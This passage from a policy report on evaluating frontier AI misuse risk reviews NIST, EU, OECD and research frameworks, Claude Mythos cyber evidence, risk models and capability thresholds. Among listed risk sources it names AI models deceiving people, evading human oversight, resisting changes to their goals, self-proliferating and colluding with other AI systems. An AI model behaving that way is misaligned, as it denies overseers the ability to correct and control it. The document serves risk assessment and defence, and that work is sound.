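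The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that the table presents capabilities as fairly separate tasks. The institute says it might be more useful to map them onto the stages of a misuse pathway. Suppose two models each do well in five of the seven categories, and so have the same total in the table. One fails at a stage that its likely user cannot manage alone, so the user gets no further than before. The other fails only at stages that the user has already mastered. A map of the pathway would show this difference and where the developer could add a safeguard to interrupt the misuse.

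Evaluators still have a practical reason to publish a table rather than a pathway map. A good map would contain new risk pathways and the specific steps in a chemical or biological attack, and the institute lists both among the information that developers may want to share only with a limited group. Evaluators may therefore have to publish a list of broad categories and keep the map they use to design tests confidential. Outsiders could then check that evaluators had covered a category, but not whether they had tested the stage that mattered.

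### Borrowed lists for cyber misuse

The appendix on cyber misuse has no comparable table. Instead, the U.S. AI Safety Institute refers developers to lists that network defenders already use. One is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Another is the cyber kill chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an intrusion into stages from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal. The institute also refers developers to government advisories about particular hacking groups.

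Defenders can write such lists because they see so many attacks. The institute describes a large body of existing work on cyber threats, but says that limited data on past chemical and biological attacks makes even the baseline risk hard to estimate. The kill chain is also already organized as a pathway, which the institute thought might be a better way to sort capabilities in biology. An evaluator can check each stage for bottlenecks that a model might remove by automating slow work, raising the success rate or helping less skilled attackers.

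However, these catalogues describe what human attackers do, and an evaluator can't judge how hard a task is from its name in a catalogue. The institute gives the example of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software. The same heading could cover a common flaw in a website's database queries and a flaw in a hardened operating system, which is much harder to find and usually more damaging. Skill with one type of flaw may also be weak evidence of skill with another. A model that finds errors in how a program manages memory may miss a design flaw in a login system.

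The level of performance that matters also depends on the attack. Someone attacking a practice copy of a system can let a model try hundreds of times, so a success rate of 1% may be enough. Against a closely monitored network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, so the same rate would be nearly useless. A category called "exploitation" covers both cases, so the evaluator has to specify the type of target, the number of attempts and how much help the model gets from a person.

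The institute also asks developers to consider groups of capabilities that would let a model carry out several steps, or a whole attack, by itself. Evaluators who rely on a catalogue of techniques can overlook whether a model can combine them. A model might pass a separate test for each of ten techniques and still stop following its plan halfway through an attack that needs all ten.

### From nine dangerous capabilities to the EU's three lists

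NIST's appendices each cover one field, while *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) covers several. It contains the best-known early list of dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, which has nine entries: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (its ability to spread copies of itself). The paper also separates tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it is inclined to use them for harm.

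No single list has formally replaced theirs. In the United States, NIST's draft appendices go into more detail on fewer subjects. The closest successor in breadth is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one of three chapters in the code for general-purpose models, alongside those on transparency and copyright that the European Commission publishes with it. It applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. An appendix lists possible sources of that risk under three headings:

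- Capabilities (14): hacking; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception; working autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning and strategy; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling several media, such as text and video; using tools; and controlling physical systems.
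- Propensities (10): departing from human intent; departing from human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucination and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; seeking power or resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems; and coordinating badly or coming into conflict with them.
- Affordances and other sources (13): access to tools, computing power or physical systems; ability to operate at scale; release strategy; level of human oversight; guardrails that people can remove; exposure to theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; the balance between attackers and defenders; fragile surroundings; lack of transparency; interaction with other AI systems; and unsuitable uses.

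The list of capabilities covers nearly everything in the 2023 list, though it merges deception with persuasion and has no separate entry for political strategy. Seven entries are new, including tool use, control of physical systems and evasion of oversight. The larger change is the addition of full lists of propensities and affordances. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to look beyond capabilities for sources of risk and always assess four specified risks.

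The three lists are most useful together. The code does not pair up their entries, but an evaluator could do so like this:

| Concern | Capability | Propensity | Affordance or other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Using capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive | Number of users |
| Escape from control | Evading human oversight | Resisting changes to its goals | Level of human oversight |
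| Hacking | Offensive cyber skills | Lawlessness | Access to tools, and the strength of the target's defences |

A company that tested only a model's capabilities could learn that the model is able to evade its overseers, but not whether it ever tries to or whether anyone would be monitoring it.

Some entries are hard to use. "Capabilities that could cause" violations of fundamental rights are defined by their result, so the evaluator has to work out which skills to test. Most frontier models can already handle several media and use tools, so a company learns little from those entries about how its new model differs from the last one. Several propensities, such as bias and unreliable performance, describe how well a model works more than what it chooses. Two of them also appear as risks in NIST's AI 600-1, which calls hallucination "confabulation" and includes discriminatory bias under harmful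 bias. The same test result could therefore count as evidence of a harm in an American report and of a propensity in a European one.

The affordance list is the loosest. It includes the model's surroundings, but also properties of the model (such as how easily someone can remove its guardrails) and conditions in the world (such as how many malicious people might want to use it). This mix fits the heading, which includes the words "other systemic risk sources", but it means an evaluator cannot assume that a company could switch off everything on the list.

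*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows a company to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, but low benchmark scores are not enough. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk materially. For example, if a company gives an already assessed model control of customers' email accounts, its test scores may not change, but the new access might be enough to prevent the company from treating it as similarly safe.

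The AI Act still puts capability first, defining systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A strong tendency to lie in a weak model would not meet that definition. The standard also rises as models improve, so a capability that is high-impact this year may fall behind the frontier next year while remaining just as useful to a criminal.

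### Abilities measured against people

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help policymakers understand how AI's abilities compare with people's, rather than to list dangers. The nine indicators cover language, dealing with other people, solving problems, creativity, thinking critically (including about one's own thinking), learning and remembering, vision, handling objects, and robotics. The OECD calls handling objects "manipulation", a term the EU's list uses for influencing people.

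Each indicator has five levels. According to the OECD, level 1 covers abilities that AI systems have long had and that nobody disputes, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. An expert group rates the most advanced systems of all kinds, including robots, and explains what they would need to reach the next level. The work took five years. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report and another 25 reviewed it.

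These levels provide a scale of ability, which the EU's lists and NIST's table lack. The EU's list has an entry for planning but no scale for it, so a company can record that a model plans without recording how complex its plans can be. With an agreed scale, policymakers can also follow progress without understanding individual benchmarks. The OECD has since compared the ratings with the abilities that different occupations require, to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI.

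The indicators are much less useful for testing whether a frontier model is dangerous. Hacking draws on problem solving, knowledge, language and critical thinking, and a higher score on any of them could reflect better medical advice as easily as better cyberattacks. The scale also stops at human equivalence, so it has no level for a model that finds software flaws about as well as an expert but checks a thousand programs in the time the expert needs for one. Such a model is far more useful to an attacker than the expert is.

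The indicators can still help evaluators look for gaps in a list of dangers. If models suddenly improved at social interaction, for example, an evaluator could ask which harmful tasks depend on that ability and whether current tests cover them. The rating would not identify those tasks, so the evaluator would need to do further work to find them.

### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. Some people thought the company was exaggerating. The model was a major advance in some skills but not in others.

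*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development. An exploit turns a known weakness into a way of doing something unauthorised, such as running the attacker's own code. An attacker who doesn't already know of a weakness needs both skills.

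The evidence was clear for exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had found the two models close together, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. Models already scored close to the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher.

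To assess discovery, the reviewers looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations, because no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for improvement. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Greater capability may not explain all of this rise, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their software with the model. With that much more searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

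A smaller case suggests the same. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools to look for flaws before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This one case is not conclusive, because curl had been checked so carefully that there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too, so the size of the practical gain was unclear.

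IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* groups the evidence differently, describing significant advances in discovery, exploit generation and automated attacks alike. Epoch AI's more cautious view of discovery is better supported because it accounts for the extra spending. Evaluators should still describe the gain in discovery as unclear rather than small, because without a suitable benchmark, nobody had measured how well the old and new models found flaws on the same budget.

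Hacking skill may need more than two categories, because keeping a long attack going may be a separate skill from finding a flaw or exploiting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "continued" improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, where a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and "significant" improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, the April version completed one of the simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

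The skills also support each other. A model can try to exploit a possible flaw it has reported, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. The reviewers thought this was part of the reason for Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms, which saves defenders many hours of checking. Better exploit development can therefore make discovery more useful even if the model finds no more flaws.

### How fine the categories should be

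A single score for a broad category can hide important differences between models. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of tasks that involve exploiting known software flaws and 40% of tasks that involve finding new ones, while another succeeds at 65% of each. With equal weights, both have a cyber score of 65%. A criminal with a list of published flaws that companies have been slow to fix would prefer the first model, while a software company looking for unknown flaws in its own product might prefer the second. Neither could tell the models apart by the single score, and neither could a regulator deciding who should have access.

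Finer categories make each result less certain if the total number of tasks stays the same. An evaluator with time for 300 tasks could put 100 into each of three categories or 10 into each of thirty. If a model passes about half the tasks, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 31 points with 10, assuming the tasks are a random sample of their category. With thirty categories, most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

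Splitting a category is worthwhile when one skill is poor evidence of the other, or when separate results would change what someone does. Exploit development and vulnerability discovery meet both conditions. Models can apparently improve faster at one than at the other, and the two call for different responses. Companies have to install fixes sooner if models get better at developing exploits, whereas defenders should get to search first if models get better at finding vulnerabilities. Splitting discovery by programming language would be harder to justify unless models turned out to do well in one language and badly in another. In biology, an evaluator might separate writing a laboratory procedure from completing it. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only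 the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a series of steps.

New category names help little if tests still mix different skills. Some of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index give the model a description of a flaw and ask it to build an exploit, which isolates exploit development fairly well. Others also require the model to find the flaw, so a higher score could come from either skill. The index also includes one benchmark on detecting attacks and another on translating plain English into computer commands. Neither measures how well a model breaks into a system, though both can reasonably be called "cyber".

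The right level of detail also changes as models improve. A single category for hacking would have lost little information when no model could exploit a serious flaw. Once models pass most of the easy tasks, evaluators need harder tasks and often finer categories. If they keep the result of every task, along with the target, the tools, the number of attempts and how much the model was told in advance, they can regroup old results under the new categories. They can't do this if they kept only one score for cyber capability.

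## Linking a capability to a harm

Lists of capabilities and harms leave out the steps between them. Even excellent malicious software written by a model harms nobody until someone gets it onto a victim's computer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that harm to public safety often requires someone to complete a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the model does.

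Take an invented gang that breaks into small companies' networks, encrypts their files and demands a ransom:

| Task | What the gang can already do | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | Search company websites by hand | Much faster searching |
| Get into the network | Buy stolen passwords | New exploits and more convincing emails |
| Spread through the network and encrypt files | Run software bought from other criminals, which often fails | Help with repairing it |
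| Collect the ransom | Use existing contacts | Very little |

A high score on a test of writing exploits is evidence about the second task only. If the gang can buy all the passwords it needs, better exploits change little. If most of its attacks fail because nobody in the gang can repair the software, a model that is merely good at fixing code could do more damage. An evaluator can't tell from the score which of these is true, because that depends on the gang.

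### From a forecast to an estimate of risk

AI 800-1 fills this gap with three practices, which a developer starts before training the model.

In Practice 1.1, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do. Since the model does not exist yet, the evidence has to come from released models that are likely to have similar capabilities. The institute calls these "proxy models" (unrelated to proxy tasks, which stand in for harmful tasks in a test). It recommends starting with models that many people have used and studied, because they offer evidence of actual misuse as well as test scores. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model. When the forecast is uncertain, the developer should test more often during training and prepare more safeguards than it expects to need.

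*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical version of this forecast. Using older models already tested in trials with human participants, researchers would fit an equation that predicts the uplift in those trials from benchmark scores. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone, and run new trials, which can take months, only for spot checks and worrying forecasts. The weakness is that each trial supplies very little data for the equation, and the new model may score higher than any model in that data.

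Practice 1.2 is to write threat profiles. Each one identifies:

1. the actor or actors who might misuse the model,
2. the chain of tasks they must complete to cause harm,
3. how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task, and
4. the harm that would result.

The glossary of AI 800-1 words the four parts differently. It starts with the malicious task that the model could help with, then covers the actor, how the actor would use the model, and the mechanism that leads to harm. The wording in Practice 1.2 is the better guide, because a developer who followed the glossary could leave out every task the model can't help with, and the attack may fail at one of those tasks.

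One capability can need several profiles. The institute notes, for example, that a criminal organisation and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. For chemical and biological misuse, it suggests three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers know their models but usually know much less about such people, so the institute expects government agencies to supply some of the profiles. Developers also have to record why they think their list covers enough, so a reviewer can dispute their specific reasons.

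Under Practice 1.3, the developer turns each profile into a risk assessment by estimating, in numbers or in words, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should account for the actors' motives and means, society's defences, how many such actors there may be, and which tools they already have. The institute also asks developers to compare past assessments with what happened after similar models came out, where that information exists. Without that comparison, a developer could make the same mistake with every new model.

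### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the model with. In comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) used existing technology and already released models as the baseline. The second draft uses a similar baseline. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it prevents little harm if criminals can already download an equally useful one.

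If marginal risk is measured against the models already available, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each adds 10% to the existing risk. All five developers could truthfully report a marginal risk of 10%, yet the final risk would be 61% higher than at the start (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. But a fixed baseline can make a company responsible for risk that others have already created. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers' baselines as inconsistent, so a reader can't compare two claims of "low marginal risk" without knowing the baseline for each.

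The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial that tested whether a model called Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, a recent model that was already available. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model assigned to them and without knowing which one it was. The sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the developers drew no conclusion about which model helped more. They did conclude that neither gave novices material uplift. Even this is a lot to infer from a small trial, which can easily miss a real effect, and the developers treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

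### Why removing one barrier may change little

The U.S. AI Safety Institute divides the obstacles to a chemical or biological attack into three kinds:

- **Technical barriers** are scientific difficulties, such as skills that people learn only by working in a laboratory. A model may lower them with detailed guidance and help when an experiment fails.
- **Operational barriers** include the need for facilities, equipment, money, time and staff, and suppliers that check their customers. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it may help someone manage with less.
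- **Motivational barriers** include never having thought of such an attack, expecting it to be too difficult, and fear of being identified. A model may make the work look manageable, or reduce the need for collaborators.

The institute notes that an actor who overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones may be able to do only limited damage. For example, suppose an actor in an invented four-stage attack has an 80% chance of producing a sound plan, a 5% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of making the weapon work and a 50% chance of releasing it. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The chance of completing the attack is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 in 1,000. Even a model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 2.5 in 1,000, while one that raised the third stage from 10% to 40% would bring it to 8 in 1,000.

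A model can therefore increase the risk most at the stages with the lowest chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) makes the same point about hacking and recommends using risk models to find these bottlenecks so that researchers can design benchmarks for them.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a stage may be completed in several ways. If an actor can try three independent ways of getting the materials, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 14%, so an estimate that counts only one of them would be almost two-thirds too low. Anterola and colleagues also argue that physical and practical obstacles still limit biological attacks, but that automated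 laboratories and AI systems that guide people through experiments are weakening those obstacles.

The remaining barriers depend on the kind of actor, so an average across actors would describe none of them well. CSIS pictures a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, AI supplies others, and some are still missing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes four kinds of actor. Lone actors gain information but still struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can combine the same information with their members' skills and equipment. Insiders can get around checks on identity and authorisation, which makes safeguards in the model less effective. States may gain least in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a small improvement may matter more when a state makes it.

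Tests also suggest that a model can lower some barriers more than others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a model gave no detectable scientific help with chemical weapons, but that one measure of its operational help came close to the level the evaluators considered material. A test of chemistry alone would not have detected the operational help.

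### More attempts, more successes, more attackers

For cyberattacks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways in which a model could increase harm:

- **Automation** lets attackers make more attempts with the same resources, for example by adapting malicious software to each target.
- **Attainment** raises the success rate. Personalised phishing emails may fool more people than generic ones, but they take longer to write, so many attackers don't bother.
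- **Accessibility** lets more people attack, for example because a model coaches beginners through each phase.

Cyberattacks are too common for anyone to estimate the likelihood of each one. The institute suggests starting instead with the total harm a type of attack causes now, including indirect losses and the cost of defences, and then estimating how much a capability would increase that harm.

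Its example is a model that automates a task taking up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each attack. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If everything else stays the same, the harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 of the baseline. This assumes perfect efficiency. If attackers had to spend half the saved time checking the model's work, the harm would rise to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the baseline.

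The example can be extended to cover all three effects. The following formula and numbers are an illustration and do not come from NIST:

harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × damage per success

Suppose one capability increases attempts per actor by a factor of 1.25, as in NIST's example. A second raises the success rate from 10% to 12%, a factor of 1.2. A third adds one new attacker for every ten existing ones, a factor of 1.1. If damage per success does not change, the three capabilities together multiply harm by 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65, a 65% increase over the baseline.

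A developer who assessed each capability separately and added the results would get 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55, which is 0.10 less than the combined effect of 0.65. The sum is too low because it ignores that the new attackers also make more attempts and that the extra attempts also succeed more often. The gap grows quickly with larger effects. If each capability doubled its factor, harm would be eight times the baseline, an increase of 7, but the separate assessments would add up to only 3. Assessing capabilities one by one can therefore understate their joint effect and change decisions about safeguards. A company that required stronger safeguards for any capability that added more than 0.3 would require none here, although the model as a whole adds 0.65.

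Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which may not be true. New attackers are probably less skilled than experienced ones. If new attackers succeed half as often, the joint addition falls from 0.65 to about 0.58, and the sum of the separate assessments falls to 0.50.

The institute also warns that harm in its own example may not grow in proportion to the number of attacks. Harm may grow more slowly if attackers have already chosen the easiest targets and each new one is harder to break into. It may grow faster if cheaper attacks attract more attackers, in which case automation also increases accessibility. The institute advises developers to work out the likely direction of such effects and correct for them, or to use a model that includes them.

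### Rare, very large events

Scaling up a baseline works poorly for events that have rarely or never happened, such as an attack that shuts down a country's electricity for weeks. For these, the institute suggests multiplying the event's impact by how much the model increases its likelihood. For example, if such an attack would cost $50 billion and a model raises its yearly likelihood from 0.2% to 0.3%, the marginal risk is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year.

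The result is only as reliable as the estimate of likelihood. If one expert thinks the model adds 0.01 percentage points and another thinks it adds a full point, their results are $5 million and $500 million. The institute recommends combining independent expert estimates or studying major past attacks, but neither method provides many cases for checking the result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the lack of reliable risk estimates is probably one reason developers rely on trials with human participants for chemical and biological risks. These trials measure how much better people perform with a model, but not how many people will attempt an attack.

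### What recent risk models estimate

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to quantify whole threat profiles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model uses the four factors in the formula above and breaks the success rate down by the steps of the attack. SaferAI, a research organisation, led the project.

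The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular benchmark tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. A computer then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total yearly losses.

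AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimate in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers. Part of the drop came from the way the estimators described their uncertainty, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor. The reasons given were that more attacks raise the risk of being caught and that attackers lack the infrastructure for more. So in NIST's example of automation, saving a fifth of an attacker's time won't produce a quarter more attacks if something other than time limits the attacker.

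The results are also less certain than their detail suggests. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the rest, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both the humans and the model assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

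The risk models have also quickly become outdated. The researchers assumed that the best AI could solve 55% of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. This is much closer to the researchers' second case, in which AI solves every task in both benchmarks and the estimated risk is significantly higher.

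Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause an additional $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. That is about 14% of the baseline they started from, an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

All the dollar figures are proportional to the baseline, so the baseline's confidence interval alone produces a tenfold range. The harm estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. The table below combines their sensitivity tests with the effect of the baseline, calculated by scaling the dollar figures in proportion to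 it.

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | About $14 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | About $136 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents half of the added harm from low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents all of it | About $18 billion |

These rows do not cover all the uncertainty. Apart from the baseline, Anterola and colleagues set most of the important inputs themselves, including how the baseline divides among types of attack. They call the calculation illustrative and are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, where it applies to damage from a single incident, but most of their total comes from many small attacks. A total above $1 billion therefore does not mean that a catastrophe of the kind the law covers has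 become likely.

Anterola and colleagues give no comparable figure for biology, partly because there are so few past attacks to estimate from. They also found no biological test that covers the whole chain, still leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by others in the field. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts raised further difficulties, including uncertain biological data and laboratory skills that are hard to measure. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless built a simple model for converting test results into estimates of risk, based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. Such a model can make an expert's assumptions explicit, but no one can confirm those assumptions using attacks that have never happened.

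### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The first draft of AI 800-1 advised developers to decide how much misuse risk they would accept, and to release a model only if its estimated risk was within that limit. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objected in their comments on the draft that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model.

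Some researchers recommended capability thresholds, which several leading developers already used, as a workable substitute for estimates of real-world harm. A developer decides in advance which capabilities would be a concern, then tests for them. It may release the model if the model lacks those capabilities or if adequate safeguards are in place. Checking whether a model completes a simulated attack is much more reliable than estimating how many real attacks will follow.

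The tenfold ranges in the later risk models support the objection. If a company's limit were $50 billion a year, Anterola and colleagues' central estimate would rule out public release, while the low end of their baseline would allow it. An executive who wanted to release the model could choose a defensible estimate below the limit. Setting a threshold before the test makes this harder.

The reply is that a capability threshold still assumes a view of risk. Someone has to decide that a model that completes a simulated attack needs stronger safeguards and one that gets two-thirds of the way does not. That decision depends on a belief about what attackers could do with each model, even if nobody has written it down. Murray and colleagues add that a developer who never estimates risk can't show how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers'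 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, gave one framework 25% for grounding its thresholds in risk modelling, because the framework contained no argument that the thresholds would keep the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

Schuett and colleagues largely accept this point. They describe risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, but want developers to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and also as one input to decisions. Anterola and colleagues use their own risk model in the same way. Their lowest proposed threshold for hacking is met when a model, within a fixed computing budget, completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They argue that this threshold would stand even if their dollar figures changed, because no model had completed the attack before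 2026. That is a good reason to think the threshold marks a real change in capability. But the change matters only if the simulation resembles attacks that hurt people, so the threshold still depends on a view of risk, though a rough one is enough.

The remaining disagreement is therefore about where in the decision to use the uncertain estimate. For now, it is better to use it to set thresholds, because experts can then debate the estimate before a release is at stake, and evaluators can answer a narrower question that they can test. The second draft of AI 800-1 moves toward this approach by recommending that developers match safeguards to expected capabilities in advance, although it still recommends that they consider how much risk they are willing to accept.

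Capability thresholds omit two things that only a risk estimate can capture. The first is the joint effect of several capabilities that each stay below their own threshold, as in the calculation that gave 1.65. The second is access, which affects the risk but not the capability. Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. The percentage depends on their uncertain inputs, but it gives auditors something specific to investigate, such as how often identity checks let the wrong people through. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that numbers alone are not enough, and that a threshold is meaningful only if it leads to a definite decision or action.

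## Turning a category into a test

A capability threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a model has reached it, and they need more than a category's name to do that. For example, "laboratory assistance" in NIST's table of chemical and biological tasks could mean explaining why an experiment failed, choosing the next experiment, or coaching a beginner for two months. A model might explain failures well but coach badly, so the evaluator has to decide who needs the help, what they are trying to do and what counts as success.

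### Three ways to test laboratory assistance

The quickest method is a set of questions with known answers. For example, experts describe a few hundred experiments that went wrong, agree on the explanation for each, and have a computer compare the model's answers with theirs. The set can run in an afternoon and costs very little to run again on the next model, but writing it is expensive. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that one leading set of virology questions cost $0.4 million and a broader set on biology research cost $2.9 million. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialties.

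However, whoever writes such a question has already done part of the work by picking out the relevant facts and putting them in technical terms. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts matter.

A more demanding method gives the model a realistic piece of work and grades the result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) collected 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories doing drug discovery and genomics. It gave AI agents the records available just before each decision and asked what to do next. It then graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, a weakness that troubleshooting questions could easily miss.

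Experts have to prepare and check graded tasks, so there are usually few of them. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 34% to 48%. An agent can also lose marks for proposing a sensible experiment that the laboratory didn't choose. Even a perfect written plan doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out.

To find that out, evaluators need human participants. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how the two groups do. A 2025 trial of laboratory novices cost $1.9 million, less than the larger question set, but according to METR, four people worked on it for more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

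### The choices in Appendix C

Appendix C of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 sets out the choices behind any such test. It lists six environments, in which the model can answer plain questions, answer questions with the help of tools, operate a computer, talk to people, act on the physical world (directly or by advising someone), or do any of this in a simulation. Evaluators can grade the results in three ways: a computer compares answers with known ones, an expert or another model applies a rubric, or the evaluator checks whether something happened, such as whether a program ran or an experiment worked. The institute warns that using a model as the grader can introduce further errors.

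The evaluator also chooses whether to test the model alone or working with a person. Many tasks can't be divided neatly between the two, and the institute considers testing them together the only way to get a directly meaningful result on such tasks. Laboratory assistance is one example, because the model is helping a person do the work.

Test designers also choose what the result will be used to claim. A few tests are realistic enough to show how useful a model would be to an attacker. Most support only a comparison with another model or with people. For example, a score of 60% on troubleshooting questions is of little use by itself for judging how dangerous a model is. The score would be mildly reassuring if another model had scored 58% and criminals had used that model for a year with no visible effect.

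The most important part of the appendix describes five ways a test can relate to the harmful task. The last column of the table below is partly interpretation.

| Relation | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | How well the model does at the harmful task itself |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless substance with properties similar to a dangerous one | Nearly as much, if the safe version is just as hard |
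| Subtask | Helping a novice with one especially difficult step | Failure suggests that the whole task would fail, but success leaves the other steps open |
| Similar capabilities | Studying how scientists use the model in ordinary laboratory work | Only as much as the two tasks have in common |
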